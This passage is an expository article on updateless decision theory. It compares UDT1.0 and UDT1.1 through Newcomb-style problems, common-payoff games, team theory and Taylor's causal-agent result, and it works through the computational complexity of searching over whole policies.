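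The equation therefore doesn't specify what the agent would do after other observations. Yudkowsky and Soares show this in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box full, would leave the other box, which holds $1,000. When the agent sees the large box full, the expected payoff it calculates for each choice depends on q, the probability that it would take both boxes if the large one were empty. Leaving the $1,000 has an expected payoff of 990,000 + 10q dollars, and taking both boxes has one of 10,010 + 990q. Leaving it is better for every q from 0 to 1, so the agent can choose without knowing what it would do on seeing the large box empty.

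In the two-copies problem, the corresponding probability matters. Copy 1 varies the function's output on 1, while P and G determine how likely each output on 2 is. If copy 1 thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose A or B, and the graph shows no dependence between the two outputs, A and B are tied. The published equation then has the same difficulty as UDT1.0.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares state that their preferred version of FDT chooses policies, and that the difference matters in certain dilemmas with several agents but not in their paper. An older version of LessWrong's article stated that FDT "doesn't include the UDT1.1 fix", a sentence missing from the January 2025 version. That sentence is accurate for the published equation but not for the version Yudkowsky and Soares preferred. One reader suggested writing the preferred version by adding a single node for the agent's policy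 to the graph. Every individual decision would depend on this node, and the agent would vary it instead of one decision at a time.

Several LessWrong contributors questioned whether the difference matters only when there are several agents. One gave an example of a single agent that wakes in a red or a blue room and presses button A or button B. A predictor works out which button the agent would have pressed in the other room, and the agent gets $100 if the buttons differ. The four policies rank the same as in Dai's problem. The problem also has the same structure if one person wakes in a red room one day and a blue room the next, with no memory of the first day, and gets $100 for pressing different buttons.

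Soares agreed that the difference is not limited to dilemmas with several agents. He still thought that choosing a policy helps only when success requires something like coordination among several instances of the same algorithm before they make their observations.

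## When choosing outputs one at a time finds the best policy

If choosing a policy helps only when instances of the agent need to coordinate, then UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 should agree when no coordination is needed. Treating the agent at each history as a separate player in a game helps identify these cases.

### A game with one shared payoff

Choosing a policy can be modeled as a game with one player at every history where the agent may have to act. Each player's move is the agent's action at that history, so a complete list of moves is a policy. Every player's payoff is the expected utility of that policy under the prior.

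The players all receive the same payoff, so they never disagree about which result is best. They cannot face a prisoner's dilemma with one another, and they can go wrong only by failing to coordinate. They share a payoff only because the agent is updateless. If it updated, the player at each history would count only the worlds still possible there, and the players' payoffs could differ.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of moves in which no player can do better by changing its own move while the others keep theirs. In this game, the equilibria are the *locally optimal policies*, those the agent cannot improve by changing its action at only one history. A *globally optimal policy* has the highest expected utility of all policies.

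Every globally optimal policy is an equilibrium. If a player could raise the payoff by changing its move, the policy with that one change would have a higher expected utility, so the original would not be optimal. But an equilibrium need not be globally optimal, because being an equilibrium only rules out improvements from one change at a time. Changing the move at any single history may make a policy worse, even though changing the moves at two histories together would make it better.

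### Ten dollars or twenty

The earlier coin game, in which the agent gets the $10 or $20 it chooses only if it would have chosen the same sum on the other side of the coin, has an equilibrium of this kind. The four policies have these expected utilities:

| | $10 on tails | $20 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on heads | 10 | 0 |
| $20 on heads | 0 | 20 |

Taking $20 on both heads and tails is globally optimal. Taking $10 on both is only locally optimal, because changing the action on heads alone or tails alone lowers the payoff from 10 to 0. The agent has to change both actions to reach 20.

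Suppose the agent has seen heads and follows UDT1.0. Let q be the probability it gives to its counterpart on tails choosing $20, and suppose that q is the same whichever action the agent is considering. Then

EU($20) = 20q

EU($10) = 10(1 − q).

The agent takes $20 only if 20q > 10(1 − q), that is, if q > 1/3. With q = 0.2, taking $20 is worth 4 and taking $10 is worth 8, so the agent takes $10. If it has the same expectation on tails, it takes $10 there too. UDT1.1 does not need q, because it compares the values of the four policies, which are 10, 0, 0 and 20, and takes $20.

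UDT1.0 can also get this right if its mathematical intuition module connects the two choices. Let m be the probability that the counterpart chooses $20 if the agent does, and n the probability that the counterpart chooses $10 if the agent does. Taking $20 is better whenever m is more than half of n. If the module assigns probability 1 to the choices matching, m and n are both 1, and the agent compares $20 with $10.

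### Does UDT1.1 select equilibria or make them reachable?

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a forum post, observes that if all players in a game have the same utility function, "everyone using UDT" is a Nash equilibrium that gives them the highest expected utility they can get. The author concluded that a player could use UDT without assuming that the others do. But a reader pointed out that a player may do worse by playing its part in the best policy if its partners have settled on something else. In the coin game, taking $20 earns nothing if the counterpart takes $10. The author accepted that a player would be "justified in assuming" that the others use UDT, but remained unsure about the whole idea.

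Another commenter thought the argument described UDT1.0 better than UDT1.1, because players who each respond well to the others can be stuck in a poor equilibrium. In the commenter's example, the stag hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone catches nothing, so both hunting hares is also an equilibrium. On this view, UDT1.1 adds a way to select the best equilibrium.

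The author disagreed, and saw UDT1.1 as fixing how UDT1.0 handles observations. The author intended two games to separate this fix from equilibrium selection. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

- In the first game, both win $100 if both press button 1, and both win $200 if both press button 2. They get nothing if they press different buttons.
- In the second game, the experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Both win $500 if both obey and $100 if only one obeys. They get nothing if neither does.

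The first game has two equilibria with different values, so the players have to select one. According to the author, UDT1.0 can do this. Alice and Bob receive the same input, so if they run the same algorithm, a single output determines what both of them press, and the algorithm compares a value of 100 with one of 200. The second game has only one equilibrium, in which everyone obeys, so there is nothing to select. The author nevertheless claimed that UDT1.0 cannot solve it.

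The claim assumes a strict version of UDT1.0 that acts only on what it can prove. When it receives an input, it searches for proofs of statements such as "if all my instances with this input press button 1, the utility is 500". It can't readily find such a proof in the second game, because the other player may have received the other instruction, and the statement doesn't specify what that player does. UDT1.1 searches for proofs about complete mappings from instructions to buttons, which determine the utility.

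The commenter was thinking of a version with probabilities, and could not see the difficulty. Obeying looks better unless the agent believes that its own obedience makes the other player less likely to obey. To check this, suppose Alice and Bob run the same algorithm and all four pairs of instructions are equally likely. The algorithm has four policies:

| Button pressed when told 1 | Button pressed when told 2 | Expected utility |
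|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 | 175 |
| 2 | 2 | 175 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

An algorithm that always presses button 1 wins 500 when both players are told 1, 100 in each of the two cases where they are told different numbers, and nothing when both are told 2. The average is 175, and the same calculation gives 175 for always pressing button 2.

Now suppose an instance of UDT1.0 is told to press button 1, and its module holds the output for "told 2" fixed while it compares buttons. If the algorithm obeys when told 2, obeying when told 1 yields 500 and disobeying yields 175. If it disobeys when told 2, obeying when told 1 yields 175 and disobeying yields 0. Obeying is therefore better whatever the module predicts about the other output, so the commenter is right.

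If the module instead assumes that the agent presses the same button after either instruction, each button is worth 175. A rule that breaks ties in favour of the lower number then makes every instance press button 1, and the agent earns 175 when it could have earned 500.

An agent that updated on its instruction would avoid this tie, even if it believed that all outputs change together. Once told 1, it would value button 1 at ½ × 500 + ½ × 100 = 300, and button 2 at ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50. UDT1.0 does not update, and on this reading its candidate outputs no longer depend on the instruction either, so the instruction has no effect on the calculation.

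Whether two outputs count as "the same" can also depend on how someone labels them. If the module assumed that all instances obey or all disobey, UDT1.0 would compare 500 with 0. The post describes a variant of the two-copies problem in which both copies prefer one of the two mismatched outcomes, so the best policies no longer tie. If the preferred outcome is worth 20 and the other 10, swapping the names of one copy's options turns this variant into the coin game above. But assuming that both outputs will be identical solves the coin game and yields a payoff of 0 in the variant.

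The author acknowledged that the difference between the two algorithms might be less clear with probabilities instead of proofs, and that nobody would know until someone formalised the mathematical intuition module. The two sides were partly describing different versions of UDT1.0. A search over whole policies selects the better of two equilibria in the coin game. In the button game, it reaches the only equilibrium, which UDT1.0 may or may not reach by itself.

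### Payoffs that add up

UDT1.0 has no such trouble with Dai's urn, where each prediction receives a separate score. The general condition behind this case is that expected utility is a sum of terms, each depending on the action at a single history. If a policy π takes action π(h) at history h, the condition is

U(π) = u₁(π(h₁)) + u₂(π(h₂)) + u₃(π(h₃)) + …

Changing the action at h₁ changes only the first term, by the same amount whatever the agent does elsewhere. The best action at h₁ therefore maximises u₁, and a policy that takes the best action for each term maximises the sum. Such a game can still have several equilibria if some actions tie, but they all have the same expected utility. The original counterfactual mugging meets the condition because its sum has only one term.

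The condition guarantees success only if the agent holds its other outputs fixed while comparing actions. Suppose the experimenter changed the button game to pay $100 for each instruction obeyed, with no bonus for obeying both. Expected utility would then be 100 for obeying when told 1 plus 100 for obeying when told 2, so the condition would be met. A module that assumed all outputs move together would still value each button at 100 and find a tie. The other outputs don't affect which action is best when the payoffs are added, but they affect the module's comparison because it mistakenly believes they change with the present output.

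Additivity is also a stronger condition than the agent needs. The original button game is not additive, because obeying one instruction alone is worth 175 but obeying both is worth 500. Obeying is still better at each history, whatever happens at the other.

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) studied the same condition for an agent that forgets. He used versions of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put a person called Beauty to sleep, wake her once or several times depending on a coin toss, and erase her memory of each awakening. In his *additive games*, Beauty's actions don't affect how many times she wakes or what she knows when she does, and the effect of each action on her payout doesn't depend on her other actions.

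He showed what can go wrong without additivity in a game called Three Awakenings, which involves no coin. Beauty wakes on three days that she cannot tell apart, and presses Left or Right each time. Her payout depends on the number of times she presses Right:

| Presses of Right | Payout |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Suppose Beauty is a causal decision theorist and assumes she presses the same button on both of the other days. If she presses Left on those days, pressing Right today raises her payout from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on those days, pressing Right today raises it from $0 to $100. So she presses Right, and since every awakening is alike, she presses it all three times and collects $100, although pressing Left every time would have paid $200.

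Beauty's probabilities are correct. She knows that she will wake three times and gives each day a probability of one third. Conitzer attributed the loss to the difficulty of coordinating with her other selves. He noted that an evidential decision theorist would press Left, because she would take her own choice as evidence of what she does on the other days. UDT1.0 would also press Left if it could not randomise. Its input is identical on all three days, so it treats each candidate output as applying to all of them and compares $200 with $100.

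### Teams whose members have different information

Long before UDT, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied separate choices with a common goal in their *theory of teams*. As Theodore Groves describes the theory, members of an organisation may base their decisions on different information, but they all pursue the organisation's goal. According to *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, a team with common beliefs and preferences but incomplete sharing of information can be represented as one rational individual with imperfect recall. The common-payoff game does the reverse and represents one agent as a team.

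A team's policy is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the expected result by changing their own decision rule while everyone else keeps theirs. This corresponds to local optimality, with team members in place of histories. As in the coin game, a person-by-person optimal policy need not be the best one for the team.

Radner showed that in some *static* teams, a policy that meets the conditions for local optimality is also globally optimal. In a static team, no member's action affects what another member observes. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) states his theorem for static teams that try to minimise a loss. The loss must be a convex and continuously differentiable function of the members' actions, and certain technical conditions must hold. If the loss is also strictly convex, the optimal policy is unique.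 Some applications do not meet Radner's technical conditions, and *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) describes how Krainak and colleagues later relaxed them.

A small example shows why convexity helps. Suppose one team member chooses a number x, another chooses y, and the team's loss is (x − y)² + (x − 4)². The loss is not additive, because the best x depends on y. Given y, the first member does best with x = (y + 4)/2. Given x, the second does best with y = x. Both conditions hold only at x = y = 4, where the loss is 0. The graph of this loss is a single bowl, so at any point other than the bottom, at least one member can reduce the loss by changing only their own number.

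Convexity without smoothness is not enough. If the loss is 2|x − y| + |x + y|, the members can be stuck at x = y = 1, where the loss is 2. If either member moves alone, the loss increases, because the penalty for disagreeing grows faster than the other term can shrink. Moving together to x = y = 0 would reduce the loss to 0.

Radner's theorem does not cover the coin game, even if the agent can randomise and so vary its actions smoothly. Let x be the probability of taking $20 on heads, and y the probability on tails. Expected utility is 20xy + 10(1 − x)(1 − y). The theorem requires a payoff shaped like a single hill, the counterpart of a bowl in a minimisation problem, but this function has separate peaks at 10 and 20. The game also has a third equilibrium at x = y = 1/3, where neither player gains by changing its own probability and expected utility is only about 6.67.

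The theorem covers only policies in which each output is already the best choice given the others. In the first example above, a member who wrongly expects y to be 0 chooses x = 2. UDT1.0 would therefore still need a module that predicts its other outputs correctly, although the module has only one answer to find when the problem has a single equilibrium.

### Taylor's result about causal agents

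Jessica Taylor proved that an agent which updates and reasons causally can endorse the policy UDT selects, provided the agent counts its possible situations in a particular way. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* mentions her result as close to its own idea.

Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), an agent weighs each possible world by its prior probability multiplied by the number of times the agent has its present observation in that world. Suppose Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. SIA then gives heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, and people who accept this answer are called *thirders*. *Halfers* say 1/2, because Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once.

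The difference affects which bets Beauty accepts. Suppose that on each awakening she is offered a bet that pays $2 if the coin landed tails and costs $3 if it landed heads. Judged before the toss, accepting every time is worth ½ × $4 − ½ × $3 = $0.50. A thirder values the bet at ⅔ × $2 − ⅓ × $3, or about $0.33, and accepts. A halfer who reasons causally values it at ½ × $2 − ½ × $3 = −$0.50, and refuses. Conitzer proved that a thirder who follows causal decision theory maximises her expected payout, as judged beforehand, in every additive game, while a halfer who follows it does not in some of them.

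Taylor's result does not require additivity, but its conclusion is weaker. In her model, the world passes through a series of states until it reaches a final one, whose utility the agent receives. In each state the agent sees an observation and acts, with no memory of what came before. Several states may produce the same observation. A policy gives the probability of taking each action after each observation.

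For a given policy, let N(s) be the expected number of times the agent is in state s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a in state s on one occasion and following the policy on every other. The policy passes Taylor's test if, for every observation o, each action it sometimes takes maximises

Σ N(s) × Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the states that produce o. The numbers N(s) are the SIA weights before anyone scales them to add up to 1. Varying a single action while leaving the rest of the policy alone is causal reasoning. A policy therefore passes if an agent that follows causal decision theory and SIA, and expects to keep following the policy, has no reason to depart from it.

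Every globally optimal policy passes. To see why, take any policy and shift a small probability ε from action a to action b after observation o. The expected utility under the prior changes by approximately

ε × Σ N(s) × [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)].

If the causal agent preferred b to an action a that the policy sometimes takes, this sum would be positive. A small shift towards b would then improve the policy, so it could not have been optimal.

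Counterfactual mugging fits the model if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent and showing it heads. The agent then observes heads in two states, the real request and the simulation that Omega runs when the coin lands tails. The expected number of visits to each state is ½. Paying costs $100 in the first state and causes a gain of $10,000 in the second, so the weighted difference is ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950, the same as under the prior. Because the difference is positive, the causal agent pays.

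A policy can pass the test without being globally optimal. Suppose Beauty can randomise in Three Awakenings and presses Right with probability p each time. If she presses Right instead of Left on one occasion, her expected payout changes by 100 × (1 − 8p + 8p²). A policy with p strictly between 0 and 1 passes the test only if she is indifferent between the buttons, so this change must be zero.

| Probability of pressing Right | Gain from pressing Right once instead of Left | Expected payout | Passes Taylor's test |
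|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $200 | no |
| 0.146 | $0 | $221 | yes |
| 0.854 | $0 | $79 | yes |
| 1 | $100 | $100 | yes |

The best policy is to press Right about 15% of the time, and it passes, as Taylor's theorem requires. Pressing Right about 85% of the time also passes, even though it has the lowest expected payout of any policy. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that the policies acceptable to a causal thirder are exactly the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points* of the problem of maximising expected utility. At such a point, no permitted small change produces a first-order improvement. A local maximum meets this condition, but a local minimum can too, which is why the worst policy can pass.

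Some LessWrong contributors summarise Taylor's result by equating UDT1.0 with causal decision theory plus SIA, and UDT1.1 with both plus coordination. Dai objected that UDT1.0 coordinates better than this. A causal agent varies one act and holds the others fixed, even those that follow the same observation. UDT1.0 varies its output everywhere that observation occurs, so in Three Awakenings it can compare the payouts in the table directly and choose the best p. It may still fail to coordinate its outputs for different observations, as in the coin game.

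An agent can choose only its action in its present situation, yet judge that choice by its effect on expected utility from before the game began. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends this approach for AI and team agents, and UDT1.0 does much the same. One advantage is that the agent needs no beliefs about how it got into a situation that its current policy never reaches. It would need such beliefs if it judged from within that situation, but judged from the start, changing its action there has no effect on expected utility.

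Taylor's model covers predictors that run the agent's code, and she left open how to extend it to predictors that reason about the agent in other ways. If Omega could make its prediction without creating a copy that sees heads, an agent that sees heads would know the request was real, and a causal agent would keep its $100. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far beliefs about being in a simulation can lead causal agents to the policy that looks best in advance.

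## How large the search over policies is

UDT1.1 avoids poor equilibria by comparing every available policy, so the computation it needs depends on how many policies there are. Diffractor gave a model for counting them in *UDT1.01*.

### A model of the environment

The model has a finite set O of observations, a finite set A of actions, and n time steps. The agent may have to act after any history of fewer than n observations, including the empty history at the start. A complete history has n observations, and a utility function assigns each complete history a number from 0 to 1.

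The environment is a function e(π, h) that takes the agent's whole policy π and the history h so far, and returns a probability for each possible next observation. The environment is *policy-dependent* because the next observation may depend on any entry in the policy, including actions for histories that never occur. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every complete history, and therefore the policy's expected utility V(π). UDT1.1 selects the policy with the highest V(π).

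Counterfactual mugging fits this model with two steps and two possible observations at each. The first observation is the side of the coin, and the second is the agent's final balance. After heads, the balance is $0 if π(heads) is "pay" and $100 if it is "refuse". After tails, it is $10,100 if π(heads) is "pay" and $100 if it is "refuse", so it depends on what the agent would have done after heads. The agent acts at the start, after heads and after tails, so with two actions it has eight policies, but only the action after heads affects the balance. When the balances are divided by 10,100 to fit the utility scale, the four policies that pay have an expected utility of 0.5 each, and the four that refuse have about 0.0099.

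### Counting the policies

Write |O| for the number of observations and |A| for the number of actions. The number of histories at which the agent may act is

1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ⁿ⁻¹.

A policy assigns one of |A| actions to each of these histories, so the number of policies is |A| raised to the power of the number of histories. With two observations and two actions, there are 2^n − 1 histories and 2^(2^n − 1) policies.

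| Steps | Histories | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 6 | 63 | about 9.2 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 |

Each extra step squares the number of policies and then doubles it. This growth is *double-exponential* because n appears in the exponent of an exponent. Diffractor rounds the number of histories up to |O|^n and estimates the running time of a simple search as |A|^(|O|^n) × T(n), where T(n) is the time to evaluate one policy.

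A computer that evaluated a billion policies per second would finish the five-step search in about two seconds and the six-step search in about 292 years. A computer a thousand times faster would finish six steps in under four months, but seven steps would take it far longer than the age of the universe.

Adding an observation increases the number of policies more than adding an action does. With five steps, a third action raises the number to about 6 × 10^14, while a third observation raises it to about 3 × 10^36. Dai's version of UDT1.1 has no time steps, but the count grows in the same way. If the input is a string of b bits and there are two possible outputs, the algorithm must compare 2^(2^b) policies.

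### What the count hides about UDT1.0

UDT1.0 compares |A| outputs at each history it reaches. In a ten-step run with two actions, it reaches ten histories and evaluates 20 outputs. Even choosing an action for each of the 1,023 possible histories would require only 2,046 evaluations.

But evaluating one output is a different task from evaluating one policy. The value of taking action a at history h is

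Σ P(π | π(h) = a) × V(π),

where the sum runs over all the policies that take a at h. In a three-step problem with two actions, 64 of the 128 policies take a given action at h. A mathematical intuition module that calculated the sum term by term for both actions would evaluate all 128 policies, as UDT1.1 does. UDT1.0 is cheaper only if its module can reach an answer in some other way.

For example, the module could predict what the agent would do at each of the other six histories. That leaves one policy to evaluate for each action, or two in total. But the agent also follows UDT1.0 at those six histories, so its outputs there depend on what it predicts about the current one. The module could start from a guess, but a bad guess can lead the agent to act in a way that makes the guess correct, as in the coin game with prizes of $10 and $20. Finding the right beliefs about its other outputs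 may be the hardest part of the agent's problem, and the count of 20 evaluations doesn't include it.

### Searching once and storing the result

UDT1.1's search does not depend on its input, so the agent can run it before its first observation. McAllister points out that an algorithm that remembers the best policy never has to calculate another expected utility.

Storing the chosen policy makes every decision after the first take little computation, but the first search takes as much as before. In a ten-step run, an agent that repeated the search at every step would do only ten times as much work, which is a small factor beside 9 × 10^307.

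The stored table has one entry per history. With two actions, each entry takes one bit, so the table takes 2^n − 1 bits:

| Steps | Size of the stored policy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 128 bytes |
| 20 | about 131 kilobytes |
| 30 | about 134 megabytes |
| 40 | about 137 gigabytes |

The table grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of policies to search grows double-exponentially. An agent could therefore easily store a ten-step policy that it could never find by checking every candidate. In a ten-step run, it would use only ten of the table's 1,023 entries.

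Some policies can be given by a short rule instead of a table. In Dai's urn example, the fraction of red balls left gives the right prediction for all 671 lists of colours. But most policies have no such rule. If a table takes N bits, fewer than one policy in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter, because there are far fewer short descriptions than policies.

### An environment that rewards one policy

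Diffractor argues that no method can do much better than a complete search in every environment. For any policy π\*, there is an environment that gives the agent a good outcome if its policy is exactly π\* and a terrible outcome otherwise. In the model, the first observation could be 1 if π = π\* and 0 otherwise. Every history that begins with 1 would have a utility of 1, and every other history would have a utility of 0.

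Suppose an agent in a three-step environment of this kind can learn about the environment only by testing policies, and each failed test rules out one policy without providing any information about the others. The agent may have to test 127 of the 128 policies before it knows which one wins.

Improving a policy one action at a time does not help either. Seven policies differ from π\* at exactly one history, so a single change can turn any of them into π\*. The other 120 losing policies differ from π\* at two or more histories, so they are all locally optimal, since any single change leaves their value at 0.

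The argument may not apply to an agent that can read the environment's program, since it might find π\* written there. The argument also concerns performance in every environment, whereas UDT1.1 maximises expected utility under a prior. If the prior gave equal probability to all 128 environments of this kind, every policy would have an expected utility of 1/128, and the agent could choose any of them without searching. Diffractor concludes that progress requires considering only environments with more structure.

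A general environment also takes many numbers to describe, because it needs probabilities for the next observation for every combination of a policy and a history. With three steps, two observations and two actions, there are 128 × 7 = 896 combinations, and each needs one number. Diffractor estimates that the general case needs |O| × |O|^n × |A|^(|O|^n) numbers. An agent that followed UDT1.1 in such an environment would need all of these numbers in its prior from the start, instead of learning them from experience.

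If the agent had this enormous table, its search would take time roughly proportional to the table's length, because it could work out each policy's value from that policy's entries. The more important question is how hard the search is when the environment has a short description.

### Working backwards

The search is much cheaper if outcomes do not depend on what the agent would do at histories it does not reach. Suppose the next observation depends only on the history so far and the action the agent has just taken. The agent can then use *backward induction*:

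1. Set the value of each complete history to its utility.
2. For each history that is one observation short of complete, calculate the average value that each action leads to. Keep the best action and its value.
3. Do the same for histories that are one observation shorter, and continue back to the start.

With ten steps, two observations and two actions, the agent calculates two averages at each of 1,023 histories, or 2,046 in total. If its earlier actions also affect later observations, the histories have to include those actions too. That gives 349,525 histories and 699,050 averages, which is still a small calculation for a computer.

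Backward induction works here because the action at a history h affects only the complete histories that begin with h. As in the urn example, an agent that updated on h would choose the same action.

In counterfactual mugging, backward induction gives the wrong policy, because its comparison at the history "heads" leaves out the $10,000 that follows tails.

An agent can still use backward induction if the environment depends on its actions at only a few unreached histories and the agent knows which ones. It tries every combination of actions at those histories, and for each combination it uses backward induction to choose the remaining actions. Counterfactual mugging has one such history, so the agent runs the calculation once with "pay" fixed on heads and once with "refuse", and compares 5,050 with 100. With five such histories in the ten-step problem, it needs 32 runs and at most 65,472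 averages. Each further history of this kind doubles the number of runs.

### Agents that forget and agents in simulations

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem's description. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked efficiently, even if it can't be found efficiently. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and an *NP-complete* problem is an NP-hard problem that belongs to NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

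A player has *perfect recall* if it never forgets what it knew or did earlier in a game. *The Complexity of Two-Person Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Koller and Megiddo, 1992) gives an algorithm that finds the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff when players have perfect recall. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree, a diagram of every way the game could go. The paper also proves that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard.

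A UDT agent with an excellent memory may still face the harder problem. If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, the real agent does not know what the copy saw or did. For this reason, *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives simulated agents as an example of imperfect recall. Cooper and colleagues model Newcomb's problem in a similar way. In one of their versions, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent, and the expected payoff, calculated in advance, is $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both.

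Choosing the best strategy in advance, which corresponds to UDT1.1's choice of a policy, is NP-hard even for a single player with imperfect recall. It remains NP-hard even if the player has only two actions at each observation and never has the same observation twice in one run. The hardness proof for a closely related case with three actions is a reduction from the problem of finding a joint strategy for a team.

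The problem is NP-hard even if the player can have only one observation, provided it can randomise. UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 then face the same problem, because a policy is a single choice of probabilities. The expected utility is a polynomial in those probabilities, as in Three Awakenings, where it is a cubic function of the chance of pressing Right. With two actions the agent chooses only one number, but with many actions it must maximise a polynomial in many variables, which is hard in general. So UDT1.0 can still face a hard optimisation problem even though it doesn't search over mappings.

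### Teams that cannot communicate

*The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2025) treats a single player as a team, as in the common-payoff game, with one member for each situation the player can distinguish. This requires that no run of the game reaches the same situation twice. Choosing the team's best deterministic strategy is NP-complete in games with chance moves, even without an opponent.

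Earlier work found this difficulty in very small teams. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1982), in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, considered two agents who each make an observation and must reach compatible decisions without communicating. An efficient algorithm can determine whether they can always succeed if each has two possible decisions, but the problem is NP-complete if one of them has three or more.

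If there are only two options after each observation, ruling out one leaves the other, so a choice after one observation can force a choice after another. An algorithm can follow these consequences until it finds a contradiction or runs out of them. With three options, ruling out one leaves two, so the next choice may still be open.

But two options are enough to make the problem hard if perfect success is impossible and the team wants the best average result. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, proved that this *team decision problem* is NP-hard with two members and two decisions each, even if the loss from every outcome is either 0 or 1. They attributed the difficulty to the lack of a simple test for whether a person-by-person optimal policy is best for the team, though such policies may be relatively easy to find.

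Their paper predates UDT by more than two decades, so applying its result to UDT1.1 is an inference. Suppose Omega runs two numbered copies of an agent, gives each a further observation, and pays according to both outputs. This extends Dai's two-copies problem, and choosing the copies' policy is exactly the team decision problem. UDT1.1 is therefore NP-hard to carry out even in worlds that call the agent only twice.

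Chu and Halpern (2018), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy*, give a proof that shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause contains three *literals*, which are variables or their negations, and is satisfied if at least one literal is true. With Omega running two copies of an agent in place of their two players, the game goes as follows:

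1. Omega picks a clause at random, and then one of its three literals.
2. Omega shows one copy the variable in that literal. The copy answers "true" or "false".
3. Omega shows the other copy the whole clause. The copy names one of its literals.
4. Omega pays $3 if the second copy named the literal Omega had picked and the first copy's answer makes it true. Otherwise it pays nothing.

The agent's policy gives an answer for every variable, so it specifies a complete assignment. Whichever literal the agent names for a clause, there is a 1/3 chance that Omega picked it, so the expected payment in dollars equals the fraction of clauses for which the named literal is true. The expected payment reaches $1 only if one assignment satisfies every clause, so an algorithm that always found the best policy would solve 3SAT.

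With 100 variables and 400 clauses, Omega has only 1,200 equally likely picks and the agent has 500 possible observations, but there are about 10^221 policies. When shown a variable, UDT1.0 would compare just two answers, but the better answer may depend on the literals it would name for every clause containing that variable.

Chu and Halpern point out that the problem is trivial if the input is a table of the expected payoff of every joint strategy, because an algorithm only has to find the largest number. But the table can be exponentially larger than the game tree. Likewise, searching a fully written-out policy-dependent environment is easy relative to the length of its description only because the description is so long. The problem is also easy without the random move at the start, because the players can find the best outcome in the tree and follow the path to it.

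### Planning over many steps

The team results assume that the input lists every possible observation. When observations arrive over many steps, a problem with a short description can have exponentially many possible histories. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares this problem for one agent and for several agents with a common goal. In its models, the agents' actions affect the probabilities of moving between states of the world, and there are fewer steps than states.

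| Agents | What they observe | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One | the whole state | P-complete |
| One | partial information about the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more | different partial information | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems that have efficient algorithms, and PSPACE contains those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Mathematicians have not proved that P differs from NP or PSPACE, but they have proved that it differs from NEXP, so no efficient algorithm can solve the problem in the last row. Bernstein and colleagues expect any algorithm for that problem to need double-exponential time in the worst case.

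A single agent with partial information also has double-exponentially many policies, so the number of policies alone does not explain the jump to NEXP. That agent can work through the tree of histories one branch at a time, because its actions on one branch do not affect the others. Two agents with separate information cannot do this, because each must choose without knowing which history the other has seen.

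The proof uses the problem of tiling a large square grid. Rules limit which types of tile may be side by side or one above the other, and the type in the top left corner is fixed. Each of two agents receives a randomly chosen position from the environment, one binary digit at a time, and answers with a tile type. The agents lose a point if their answers could not both belong to the same correct tiling. They can be sure of losing nothing only if a correct tiling exists and both follow it.

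A predictor can set the same problem for a single UDT agent, although Bernstein and colleagues do not discuss predictors. Omega shows the agent a random position, asks for a tile, and predicts what the agent would have answered for the positions to the right and below. Omega pays $1 if the answer fits both predictions and the rule for the corner. The agent can earn an expected $1 only if a correct tiling exists and its policy contains the whole tiling. By this argument, which relies on no unproved conjecture, UDT1.1 has no efficient algorithm for policy-dependent environments with short descriptions.

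In a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, a position takes 20 binary digits to write. There are 1,048,576 positions, and even with two types of tile, the number of ways to fill the grid has 315,653 digits. Some cases are still easy. If the tiles are black and white, neighbours must differ, and the corner must be black, the agent can answer "black" when its row and column numbers, counted from zero, add up to an even number, and "white" otherwise. The hardness results concern the worst case, so particular cases can still have simple solutions like this one.

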